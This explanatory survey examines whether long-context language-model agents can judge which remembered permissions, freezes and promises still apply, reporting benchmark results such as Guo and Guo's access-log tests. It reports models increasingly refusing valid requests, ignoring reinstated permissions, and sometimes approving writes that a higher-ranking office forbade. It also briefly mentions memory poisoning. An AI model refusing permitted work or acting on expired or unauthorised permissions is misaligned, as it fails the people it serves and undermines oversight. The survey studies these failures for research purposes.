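# Can language-model agents with long context windows tell which remembered information still applies?

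## What does it mean for remembered information to be binding, expired or revisable?

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it use tools, such as a code editor or a mail account, over many steps. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, divides an agent into a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory that carries over between interactions, and an interface for acting and observing. The memory can hold facts, assumptions, decisions, instructions, permissions and promises from earlier in the agent's work, all called "retained items" here.

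Some remembered information sits in the context window, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens (word fragments) for current Claude models, enough for several long novels. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows.

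Other items sit in a memory store, which is a database or set of files outside the context window. The agent fetches what it needs from this store. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a version in which the model requests changes to a folder of files, the developer's program makes those changes, and the files last from one session to the next.

When a context window fills up, developers use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarizing instructions when the default summary drops something a later turn needs. The loss can be as small as one word. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts".

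### The release on Monday

Suppose it is Monday, and an agent preparing a software release has five items from the past week in its context window, word for word. On Tuesday the database team announced a freeze on changes to the production database, lasting until the end of Friday. A manager approved a deployment to the test environment. The engineers chose a logging library, and on Thursday the lead engineer replaced it with a different one. The agent promised to message the support team before the release goes live. On Saturday it looked at a dashboard and assumed that site traffic is low.

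An agent can recall and quote a piece of information without knowing whether it still applies. An item is in force if it applies now, to this task and this agent. Some items in force are binding, meaning the agent may not set them aside on its own judgment. Others are revisable defaults, which the agent may change when the evidence warrants it.

| Item | Status on Monday | What the agent has to know |
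|---|---|---|
| Database freeze | Expired | Today's date; which Friday the team meant; whether the team has extended the freeze |
| Approval for a test deployment | In force for the test environment only, if unused | Whether it covered one deployment or several; whether the software has changed since; whether the manager has taken it back |
| Low traffic | Revisable | That this was the agent's own guess; the age of the reading; a fresh reading |
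| First library | Superseded | That the lead engineer decides on libraries; that the replacement covers this release |
| Promise to the support team | Binding | Whether the message has already gone out; whether the support team has released the agent from the promise |

The items themselves contain very little of the information in the right-hand column. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of memory that one agent inherits from earlier work, illustrates this with two simulated worlds. In one, a newer record has replaced the source of a stored note, and in the other nothing has changed, yet the note reads the same in both. The study defines a note as stale when the current record withdraws what the note states. Staleness is therefore a relation between the note and the record, and a stale note's provenance, the account of where it came from, remains correct.

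Memory stores often hold some of the missing information but don't pass it to the agent. In the systems that *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines, a record can carry a timestamp and a revocation flag, but the agent receives only the text. None of those stores distinguishes a record that someone has checked and found current from one that nobody has ever checked. Anthropic's advice on expiry for its memory tool is to delete files that have gone unread for a long time, but the time since a file was last read doesn't show whether it still applies. The promise to the support team could go unread for weeks and still be binding, while an agent might open the note about the old library every day.

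*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in different terms. A record is relevant if it can answer the question and admissible if the agent may use it to answer. To be admissible, a record must belong to the right person or project, policy must permit its use, and its state (current, stale or superseded) must suit the question. A record is inadmissible if it is known to fail any of these conditions, admissible if it is known to meet all three, and unresolved otherwise. If the agent cannot find out on Monday whether the manager took the approval back, the record of that approval is unresolved, and the agent has a reason to ask.

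Whether a remembered item still applies also depends on the question. After a project switches libraries, its original choice is the wrong answer to "Which library does this release use?" but is needed to answer "Why does the code still contain calls to the old library?" Deleting superseded items is therefore a poor way to keep track of their status.

People seem to find a record's status harder to judge than its relevance. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label 207 pairs of records and questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.81 for relevance and 0.67 for whether a record was current, stale or superseded. This result comes from only one pair of annotators, but it suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the material rather than the models.

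### How an item loses force

The freeze expired because it had an end date, and that date passed. An instruction can also expire when a condition is met, as in "until the backup finishes", but then knowing the time is not enough, and the agent has to check whether the backup has finished.

The first library was superseded when someone with the authority to replace it chose another. Withdrawal, by contrast, removes a decision without replacing it. If the manager had written on Sunday evening to call off the test deployment, the approval would no longer apply. An agent searching its store for approvals would still find the old one and might never see the message that cancelled it. In an example from *Knowing the Store* (2026), a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it, and an agent that retrieves only the plan answers as if the hike were still on.

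The reason for a remembered item can also stop being true. Suppose the agent chose a noon release because traffic is low then, but Monday's dashboard shows a surge. Nobody has cancelled the release and no deadline has passed, but the agent can drop the plan at once because the plan was its own. It has less freedom with a binding item. If the database team imposed the freeze for a backup that finished on Wednesday, the agent has good reason to ask the team to end the freeze early, but it has no authority to end the freeze itself.

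Information that has stopped applying sometimes becomes binding again, too. In one history that Wang and colleagues audited, a user gives March 7 as a departure date and later writes that the original March 14 flight is going ahead.

### When the latest item is the wrong one

The rule "follow the most recent item" gets many of these cases right, including the library and the flight. It fails when the later item comes from a source without the authority to change the earlier one. For example, if a contractor comments on the release ticket on Wednesday that the freeze can be ignored, the comment is newer than the freeze but doesn't change it, because the contractor has no authority over the database. Foster similarly separates capability from authority, since being able to delete a database does not give an agent permission to do so. The agent therefore needs to know each source's authority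 rank, meaning its standing relative to other sources on the same matter.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose memory persists between tasks, describes a clinical design that keeps a patient's own account separate from the official record and flags any disagreement. The designers refuse to overwrite the record with the latest statement because they consider that a safety hazard.

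Relying on the newest message also fails when an exception is temporary. Suppose that on Wednesday night the database team allows one urgent security fix during the freeze, until midnight. On Thursday morning, that permission is still the newest message about the database, and it came from the right people, but it has expired and the freeze still applies.

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) gives an exact rule for rank and expiry in a simulated log of access permissions. Each source has a rank from 1 to 3. A new grant or withdrawal takes effect only if its rank is at least as high as that of the current record for the same service and resource. A grant may have a deadline, after which its rank falls to 0, so a source of any rank can replace it. Access is refused by default when there is no valid grant.

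If the database team has rank 2, the contractor has rank 1, and the freeze counts as a withdrawal of access, then the contractor's comment fails on Wednesday afternoon because 1 < 2. The exception comes from rank 2, so it overwrites the freeze, then lapses at midnight. On Thursday the rule still gives the right answer, which is to refuse. But *r* is now 0, so if the contractor repeated the comment as a grant, it would take effect. The rule keeps only one record for each service and resource, so the exception has erased both the freeze and its rank. This policy is consistent for a simulated log, but in an office where an exception only suspends an earlier instruction, the agent has to keep both.

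A system that relies on recency alone does worse. Guo and Guo rebuilt StateMem, a published memory design, with open models. On cases decided by rank, it stayed at or near chance because its model let the later item override the earlier one.

### Two opposite errors

An agent can err by following an item that has lapsed, such as still refusing to touch the database on Monday, or by dropping one that still binds, such as shipping the release without telling the support team. Several benchmarks describe both kinds of error. *MemFail* covers memory systems that keep "Dan likes pizza" after the user says Dan now hates it, and systems that reject "Dan likes burgers" as if it contradicted the statement about pizza. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts preserving a belief as part of the task, alongside updating it and ignoring noise. The failure types in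 *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark on agent memory poisoning, include treating expired information as valid and letting a weaker source override a stronger one.

The harm from following an expired item depends on the kind of item. An agent that obeys an expired prohibition may waste a day, but one that acts on an expired permission is acting without permission, which can be far worse.

An agent can also easily avoid one of these errors by committing the other. An agent that discarded everything older than three days would never obey an expired freeze, but it would break most of its promises. It could still get full marks on a test that counts only one kind of error. Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in a small diagnostic of 72 cases. They tried two filters that judged records from text alone, and required each to wrongly block no more than 1 percent of the evidence a question needed.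 Under that limit, neither filter detected the inadmissible records.

### Stored memory and operative context

An agent can recall an item correctly, and even know its status, but still act on the wrong information. *Operative Contexts*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates stored memory from operative context, the information that guides an agent's behavior. The distinction draws on research into common ground (what the parties to a conversation take each other to know), cognitive control and belief revision (how an agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them). *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief revision, lists three operations: expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it.

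The paper calls the failure "silent contextual misalignment", meaning that outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information guides the action without the user being able to see it. On Monday, for example, the agent might schedule the database change for next week because of the expired freeze and report only the new date. The user would see a delay but have no way to correct its cause. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how far memory distorts an agent's answers, includes a milder case in which a user asks for resources on Indian classical music. The agent finds suitable ones but still ties them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

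*Operative Contexts* proposes four stress tests, and the release can illustrate each. Conflict revision would check that the agent uses the new library. Scope control would check that the agent does not apply the test environment's approval to production. Task-demand selection would check whether the agent picks out what the current step needs, which just before launch includes the promise to the support team. Uncertainty preservation would check whether "traffic is probably low" is still a guess after three summaries or is now stated as fact.

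The paper also argues for inspectability, so that a user can see which remembered items are guiding the agent and repair them. This seems right, but operative context is hard to observe, and an agent's own list of the items it relied on may be wrong. A more dependable check is to change only one item and see whether the action changes. The two worlds in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* similarly differ by a single replaced record.

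### Larger windows

Ding and colleagues argue in their survey that larger context windows and better retrieval help an agent read what it recorded, but don't settle whether that information still applies. An agent with perfect recall would still need rules for which items to keep, which of two competing records has authority, what to do with a record when new evidence counts against it, and how a user can cancel one. For example, if a user changed a preference yesterday, the agent can still read the old one today.

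Most research has focused on retrieving stored information. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 72 with authority, and only 27 offer any way to roll back what an agent did because of a bad record. They present these counts as rough estimates, but the imbalance is more telling because they deliberately searched for work on authority and rollback. They also consider the objection that most of what agents store is disposable and needs no such care. They answer that an item needs this care if it both persists and has consequences, which includes the freeze but not the traffic guess.

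Some of their evidence is dated, because they cite 2023 work on models that overlook material in the middle of a long input, and models have improved a great deal since. Their stronger argument doesn't depend on how well a model uses its input. If the manager withdrew the approval in a phone call, even the largest context window won't contain the withdrawal.

The argument has less force when the context window contains every event that determines status. If the history includes the freeze, the exception, the dates and the ranks of everyone involved, a reader that applied the rules to it without mistakes would need no separate record of status. Guo and Guo accept this for their own access log, where replaying the events in order answers every question. However, models differ widely in how well they work out status from a full history.

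## Can a model that reads the whole history work out what is in force now?

Guo and Guo built their simulated access log to test the best case for a long context window. The prompt contains the complete history, in order, and the rules for deciding which entries count, so the model only has to read it. This is the most direct test of the question so far.

Permissions are a good subject for such a test because a mistake about whether one is still in force can do real damage. Current designs also have gaps in how they handle permissions. In the work they surveyed, Ding and colleagues found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for withdrawing a permission while the agent is running, letting it expire, or checking afterwards that the authority behind an action was current when the agent acted.

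### A log with a known answer

Each log is a list of numbered events, each one short sentence long. About two thirds of the lines are routine operational notes that change nothing. The others concern six services and four resources, such as a storage bucket. An access event grants, withdraws or reconfirms one service's permission to write to one resource, and a grant may expire at a stated event number. Three offices issue these events. The security office outranks access administration, which outranks the operations console. A service can also get access by joining a group that has it, and some resources accept writes only while a change window is open.

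Every question has the same form: may this service write to this resource now? A program works out the right answer by replaying the log from the first event. It approves the request when both of these conditions hold:

- The service has a direct grant that is still in force, or it belongs to a group with access to the resource.
- The resource needs no change window, or its window is open.

The model gets the same policy as five written rules.

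Direct grants follow Guo and Guo's rule on rank and expiry, under which an expired grant no longer blocks a lower-ranking office. The latest entry from the highest-ranking office therefore does not always decide access. Suppose the security office grants access until event 10, and the lower-ranking operations console grants it with no end date. At event 20, the service has access if the console's grant came at event 12, but not if it came at event 8, when the security office's grant still blocked it.

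A model might get some of these questions right from the general look of a log, for instance by refusing whenever it contains a lot of withdrawals. To rule this out, Guo and Guo generate the histories in pairs. The two histories in a pair share their background events, positions and wording. They differ only in the order of the deciding events, or in one field of those events, and the right answers are opposite. With the wording shortened and all the other lines left out, a pair looks like this:

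| Event | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Access administration grants the kestrel service write access to the audit bucket | The same |
| 31 | Access administration withdraws kestrel's access | Access administration confirms again that kestrel may write |
| 58 | Access administration confirms again that kestrel may write | Access administration withdraws kestrel's access |
| Right answer at event 64 | Approve | Deny |

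A model that finds all three lines but mixes up their order cannot get both histories right.

Guo and Guo call this family of pairs "restore", and it makes up a quarter of all the cases. In an "order" pair, one grant and one withdrawal swap places. In an "expiry" pair, the grant runs out either before or after the request. In a "priority" pair, a grant follows a withdrawal, and the two versions differ in which has the higher-ranking source. If the withdrawal's source ranks higher, the later grant has no effect. In a "decoy" pair, a withdrawal in alarming language names either the service in question or a different one. Two more families test group membership and change windows.

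### Reading the log and reading the current state

Guo and Guo take a model's decision from the probabilities it gives to the answers APPROVE and DENY, and they report balanced accuracy and AUC ("area under the curve"). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of requests deserving approval that the model approves and the share of other requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. AUC is the probability that the model leans more strongly toward refusal on a randomly chosen case that calls for refusal than on a randomly chosen case that calls for approval. An AUC of 1 means the model separates the two kinds of case perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. Because AUC doesn't depend on where the model draws the line between approving and refusing, a model that tells the cases apart but refuses too often can still have a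 high AUC.

The balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in 2024, falls from 0.83 after 8 events to 0.48 after 256, and its AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.53. The 7-billion-parameter version is worse throughout. The 32-billion version starts higher, with an AUC of 0.96 at 16 events, but drops to 0.65 at 256. The AUC of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, falls from 0.90 to 0.68.

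A log of 256 events fits in the context window of every one of these models. It takes about 7,000 tokens, less than half of the smallest window.

A second condition shows that the models can also apply the policy. It gives them only the current state, which is the list of permissions, group memberships and change windows that remain after the program replays the log. Each permission has one line with the current decision and the office behind it, and expired grants are marked as expired. The list doesn't contain the answer, so the model still has to combine direct grants, groups and windows. Qwen2.5-14B has an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 at every log length. Its balanced accuracy is 0.93 to 0.95 for logs of up to 32 events and 0.85 to 0.87 for longer ones. The drop seems to come from the length of the list, which grows from about 3 lines to about 27 as the log covers more services. Phi-4's balanced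 accuracy stays between 0.92 and 0.96.

So the difficulty is finding which entries still apply, and more evidence can make the answer worse. When Guo and Guo gave Qwen2.5-14B the 256-event log along with a list of the current state, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.67, even though the list already held everything the model needed. With a model of this size, keeping the full history next to a status list as a precaution can therefore reduce accuracy.

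Guo and Guo found the reading failure while preparing an experiment to compare memory designs. They had decided in advance to use only models that got at least 90 percent of each kind of case right when given a 64-event log. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B both failed, with balanced accuracies of 0.55 and 0.63. The registered plan was to stop there, but they changed it, recorded the change, and measured the decline again on fresh histories. The change of plan matters more for their memory comparisons than for the reading results.

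Models do much better on short logs when they list the relevant events in order before deciding. With this step, phi-4's balanced accuracy at 64 events rose from 0.59 to 0.88. At 256 events, phi-4 reached 0.73 and Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.64, even with up to 4,096 tokens for the working.

The benchmark's repetitive wording does not explain the failure either. Guo and Guo had phi-4 rewrite every line in different words. On the rewritten logs with 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.53 and phi-4 scored 0.50.

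### What makes a long log hard

Earlier research on overwritten values suggests that models may have trouble mainly with items that have changed many times, because the log then contains many outdated versions of the same item. To separate this cause from two others, Guo and Guo independently varied the number of updates to the permission in question, the number of events about other permissions, and the total length of the log, which they adjusted with routine notes. The table shows the change in AUC that each produced.

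| Change to the log | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 17 updates to the permission in question instead of 3 | +0.007 | −0.015 |
| 40 events about other permissions instead of 8 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| 256 lines instead of 64 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The effect of repeated updates can't be distinguished from zero, although the data would also fit an effect of up to about 0.07. The other two effects are clear. In the software release example, a freeze that the database team revised five times in a quiet week may be easier to read correctly than one it revised once in a week with two hundred messages about other projects.

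Repeated updates do cause errors, though. Guo and Guo also gave Qwen2.5-14B short extracts containing only the latest entries about one permission, where the last line always decided the answer. The model was wrong 2 to 6 percent of the time with two entries and 18 to 31 percent of the time with four. In a full log, the rest of the content has a larger effect that hides this one.

To describe the decline, Guo and Guo suppose that every line in the log carries a small, independent risk of breaking the model's link between a permission and the events that decide it. The chance that the link survives then shrinks exponentially with length. For Qwen2.5-14B, the fitted curve is roughly

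AUC = 0.5 + 0.37 × *e*^(−*T*/108)

where *T* is the number of events. This gives 0.84 at 8 events and 0.53 at 256, close to the measured 0.85 and 0.53. For the 7-billion-parameter model the constant is 69 instead of 108, so its accuracy decays faster. Lines that record an event do four to nine times as much damage as routine notes, presumably because a model can mistake them for events about the permission in question. The curve is a description and not an explanation, and it doesn't fit every model: phi-4 levels off at an AUC of about two thirds instead of continuing down to chance.

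The position of the deciding event made no detectable difference. In logs of 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B leaned more toward refusal in the correct log of a pair about three times out of four, whether the deciding event was among the last 8 lines or more than 32 lines back. If the model were losing track of old entries, it should have done much better when the deciding event was recent. Moving an important rule closer to the end of the prompt might therefore do little to reduce this kind of error, at least in logs of this length.

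### Withdrawals are remembered and reinstatements missed

As the log grows, the models increasingly err by refusing requests they should approve. Half of the requests call for refusal at every length, but Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate rises from 41 percent at 8 events to 65 percent at 256, and phi-4's rises from 43 to 94 percent. Combined with phi-4's balanced accuracy of 0.51, the 94 percent refusal rate implies that it approved only about 7 percent of the requests that had valid permission.

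Models often refuse requests that a reinstated permission allows. In the restore family at 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B refused 11 of the 19 requests that it should have approved, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 15. A withdrawal written in alarming language also made Qwen2.5-7B refuse a different service that had a valid grant.

A general tilt toward refusal would explain only part of this. When Guo and Guo chose, after the fact, the cut-off between yes and no that suited Qwen2.5-7B best, the model still reached only 0.64 at 64 events and 0.54 at 256. They also checked whether phi-4 leaned more toward refusal in the member of each pair where refusal was correct, a comparison that a general tilt cannot affect. In logs of 128 and 256 events, phi-4 got all 15 decoy pairs and 14 of the 15 order pairs right, but only 61 to 62 percent of the restore and priority pairs. It could tell a grant followed by a withdrawal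 from the reverse, but it often missed that a third event had restored the permission, or that a later entry came from an office without the rank to change the earlier one.

The prompt originally called the model an "automated decision and safety governance agent", which might encourage caution. Changing this to "access-decision assistant" moved balanced accuracy by less than 0.01, so the role description doesn't seem to be the cause. Guo and Guo suggest that prohibitions and alarm words strongly influence the model, and that a later reinstatement doesn't cancel their effect. That fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

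The wording of the reinstatements may also contribute to the errors. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote program code for the access policy and took "reconfirmation" to mean reaffirming whatever decision stood at the time, so reconfirming after a withdrawal changed nothing. Guo and Guo attribute this to the format they gave the code writer, and correctly point out that the log lines include an explicit statement that the service may write. But "confirmed again" is an odd way to announce that a withdrawn permission is back, and a more direct phrase might have reduced the errors.

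Wrongly approving a request is usually more dangerous than wrongly refusing one, and Qwen2.5-7B often did so in the priority family, despite its general tendency to refuse. In the cases it should have refused, a high-ranking office withdraws permission to write, and then an office that cannot overrule it grants permission. At 64 events, the model correctly refused only 57 percent of these cases and approved the write in the other 43 percent. It correctly refused 86 to 93 percent of the corresponding cases in the restore and order families.

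The most telling evidence on expiry comes from a second test, for which Guo and Guo had an AI agent design a new set of rules without access to their paper or code. Under these rules, an export shipment can leave the dock only if it has a valid customs clearance, a confirmed payment and no outstanding hold. Officials can revoke and reinstate clearances, and some clearances expire. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B and phi-4 fell to chance when they read 256 events, as it had with the access log.

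However, giving the models the current state did not fix their errors on expiry. The list gave a clearance as valid "through Event N" and separately gave the number of the latest event, so the model had to compare the two numbers. At 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.50 on the expiry cases and phi-4 scored 0.55. Guo and Guo then rewrote the list so that each line said whether the clearance was in force or had expired. That raised phi-4 to 0.86 and left Qwen2.5-14B at 0.50, although there were only eleven such pairs. In principle, an agent needs only an expiry date and a clock to tell that a freeze has ended, but these small models often failed to combine the two, even without a long history to read.

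### How far stronger models get

The models discussed so far are small and answer quickly. Guo and Guo also tested larger models, including some trained to reason at length before answering. Two of these, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, are open models with 32 billion parameters. The strongest model in the study is gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 120 billion parameters whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. In the table, a smaller model read the events one line at a time, and a program built the current state from them.

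| Model | Events | Balanced accuracy from the full log | Balanced accuracy from the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 256 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,024 | 0.52 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 512 | 0.92 | about 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

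Reasoning clearly helps. QwQ-32B does far better at 256 events than Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size but answers without reasoning first. However, QwQ-32B's performance drops sharply at 1,024 events. Only 25 of its 200 attempts at that length ended without a decision, so unfinished reasoning accounts for little of the drop.

The policy's complexity doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. With a log of 256 events, QwQ-32B did about as well when the answer depended on a group or a change window (0.88) as when it depended on a single direct entry (0.84). When given the current state, it got all the direct cases right.

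Before running the largest models, Guo and Guo wrote down that if the current state beat the full log by at least 0.10 in balanced accuracy at 1,024 events but not at 256, they would claim an advantage only beyond a length that depends on the model. The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this pattern. They call this length the "operational horizon" and define it as the shortest log at which the current state's lead is at least 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero.

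The horizon is at 256 events or fewer for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. For gpt-oss-120b it is above 512 and probably close to 1,024. The lead at 1,024 events was 0.12 in the original run, which is above the threshold, and 0.09 in a repeat with different random sampling, which is below it. The result was clearer on a fresh version of the shipment test. With a log of 256 events, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.98, the same as from the current state. With a log of 1,024 events, it scored 0.72, compared with 1.00 from the current state.

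A model can make too many errors to be relied on even when the log is within its horizon. The definition compares two ways of supplying the same information and allows a margin of 0.10, which is generous for a permission check. At 512 events, gpt-oss-120b is still within its horizon on the access log but gets about one decision in twelve wrong. The horizon also depends on the task and prompt as well as the model.

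These logs are much shorter than current context windows. The 1,024-event log is about 23,000 tokens long for gpt-oss-120b, so a million-token window would hold more than forty such logs. Each decision made from that log used about 28,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, compared with about 1,300 for a decision made from the current state.

Guo and Guo did not use any of the leading proprietary models as readers, and none of their readers could use tools. Stronger models had longer horizons, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger than gpt-oss-120b, so they would very likely read a 1,024-event log well. An agent that can run code could also replay the log with a short program instead of reading it. No one has yet measured whether the leading models have a horizon at 10,000 events, or whether they have any horizon within their context windows.

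### What the long-context scores of late 2026 measure

The leading laboratories do publish long-context results, and the best are close to perfect. A common test is MRCR, short for "multi-round coreference resolution". It hides several similar items, called needles, in a long artificial conversation and asks for a specific one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of asking for the second poem about tapirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, reports scores for the version with eight needles:

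| Length of the conversation in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's long-running problems. That is a fair reading as far as finding things in a long text goes. The test also requires a model to keep similar items apart and in order, as does the access log.

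But nothing in MRCR goes out of date. The second poem about tapirs is still the second poem after the user has asked for a third, and the model is told which one to return. Someone who asks an agent whether a service may write to a bucket doesn't say which of the five entries about it still applies. Google DeepMind describes the current version, MRCR v2, as testing whether a model can keep following a simple reasoning task as the text gets longer. Working out which entry still applies takes several such steps, and the number depends on the history.

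GraphWalks comes closer in this respect. It fills the context window with a long list of links between points in a network and asks which points a search from a given starting point would reach. The model has to combine many scattered lines, and one missed link can spoil the answer. Google DeepMind published these results for lengths of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, on a score that penalizes both missing and wrong points:

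| Model | GraphWalks score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |

GPT-6 Astra can thus find one needle among eight almost without error and still get a good part of a search wrong when it depends on many lines at once. Gemini 4 Carbon does well even on the search. However, every link in a GraphWalks list stays valid, and the lines could appear in any order without changing the answer. In the access log, later lines cancel earlier ones, so the answer can depend on their order.

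LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory in conversations, is a better-known test of updated information. Some of its questions concern facts about a user that have changed since the user first mentioned them. Neither OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra nor Google DeepMind's for Gemini 4 includes it, and the only tests in their long-context sections are MRCR and GraphWalks.

Even a perfect score on LongMemEval would not show that a model can work out what is in force, because it can answer such questions by taking the latest statement. Guo and Guo compared the designs of eight benchmarks, including LongMemEval, and found that none clearly tests either the return of something withdrawn or sources of different rank. Phi-4 did worst in these two families.

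OpenAI's announcement also says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, whereas GPT-6 Astra incorporates the change and keeps the rest of the task. OpenAI gives no score for this. The announcement also describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that lets the model search its earlier context windows for requirements missing from its notes. Agents should therefore lose requirements altogether less often, though a search can still return an instruction without the message that cancelled it.

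## Does an outdated version mislead a model that also sees the correction?

Many updates are simpler than those in the access log, where a model has to keep track of ranks, deadlines and reinstatements. In the release example, the lead engineer's choice of logging library simply replaces the earlier one. In several experiments, an old version still led models to the wrong answer, even though they could see the correction and the prompt explained that newer entries replace older ones.

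### One obsolete statement among four

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured this effect with prompts of only four numbered statements. They told the model to use only these statements, even where the statements contradicted ordinary knowledge, and to treat a higher-numbered statement as replacing a lower-numbered one about the same fact.

The experiment used 74 questions, each with an old answer and a new one. One question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. An early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais, who really did write the play, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, which is the correct answer within the test. The models answered every question under two conditions:

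- **Without the old version:** the newest statement and three unrelated ones, which shared no content words with the question.
- **With the old version:** the same four statements, except that the obsolete one took the place of one of the unrelated ones.

| Model | Correct without the old version | Correct with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

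The swap turned 50 right answers into wrong ones across the two models, and Poikarayil and colleagues classified all 50 wrong answers as the obsolete value. Prompt length can't explain the drop, because the prompts were equally long in both conditions. Difficulty finding the right sentence can't explain it either, because the models had only four sentences to read.

Both models are small and belong to the same family. Qwen3-14B ran with its reasoning switched off, because with reasoning on it had used up its 64-token limit before reaching an answer. With reasoning, it might have made fewer than nine errors. Under an earlier prompt that encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure, Qwen2.5-7B got 39 questions right without the old version and 9 when the old version was included. Both scores are much lower than under the final prompt, but the gap is still large.

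### More evidence, lower accuracy

Agents usually get their evidence from a search, which may return many more than four items. Poikarayil and colleagues tested the effect of this by using keyword search to retrieve statements from a history of 455 and varying how much text the search could return. Of the 100 questions, 74 had an older conflicting answer in the history and the other 26 did not.

| Limit on retrieved text | Statements on average | All questions | Questions with an old version | Questions without one |
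|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

At every limit, the text included the newest statement and, where one existed, the old version. The extra text at larger limits therefore added no new competing answer, but it made choosing between the two versions harder. In a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69 percent at the smallest limit to 58 percent at the largest. Eighteen answers went from right to wrong, and in each case the model switched to the obsolete value.

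When a model misses an update, developers often retrieve more text. This helps if the search failed to find the update, but these results suggest it can hurt if the update is already in the context. Similarly, Qwen2.5-14B did worse when the full access log was added to a correct list of permissions.

### Is it age or world knowledge?

Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the experiment, which is that the old statements tend to be true and the new ones false. If the latest statement gives Oderzo as the capital of Australia and a model answers "Canberra", it may be relying on the older statement or on what it learned in training.

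World knowledge favors the old answers. When Qwen2.5-7B got the questions without any statements, it correctly answered 19 of the 26 that had no conflict and none of the 74 that had one. But world knowledge alone didn't override the update. Without the old statement in the prompt, the same model made no errors, giving "Oderzo" and all the other updated answers even though they are false. It went wrong only when the prompt also contained a statement that agreed with its world knowledge.

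Poikarayil and colleagues suggest separating the causes by reversing the order, so that the true statement is the newer one, or by using unfamiliar names. The distinction matters for agents because most of what they have to keep track of, such as which logging library a team chose last week, is not in their training data. If world knowledge causes most of the errors, an agent should make fewer mistakes about the library than about the capital of Australia.

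### FactConsolidation and LongMemEval

The confound comes from FactConsolidation, the task that supplied the questions. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built it as part of MemoryAgentBench, a collection of memory tests. They paired true facts with false rewrites, always put the rewrite later, and joined many pairs into histories of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. They state in the prompt that newer facts have larger serial numbers.

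On questions that depend on a single fact, GPT-4o scored 92 percent with a history of 6,000 tokens and 88 percent with 32,000. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 100 to 61 percent over the same range. Three models had windows large enough for the whole history at 262,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 30 percent, GPT-4.1-mini scored 36 and GPT-5-mini scored 78. GPT-5-mini had the smallest window of the three, so window size was a poor guide to the score.

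Later work has raised the scores by splitting the task into two steps. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, had a model list every retrieved statement that matched the question, with its serial number, and then picked the newest. With this method, GPT-4o-mini scored 82 percent and GPT-4o scored 93 percent at 262,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored 61 percent when it answered directly from the same ten retrieved statements.

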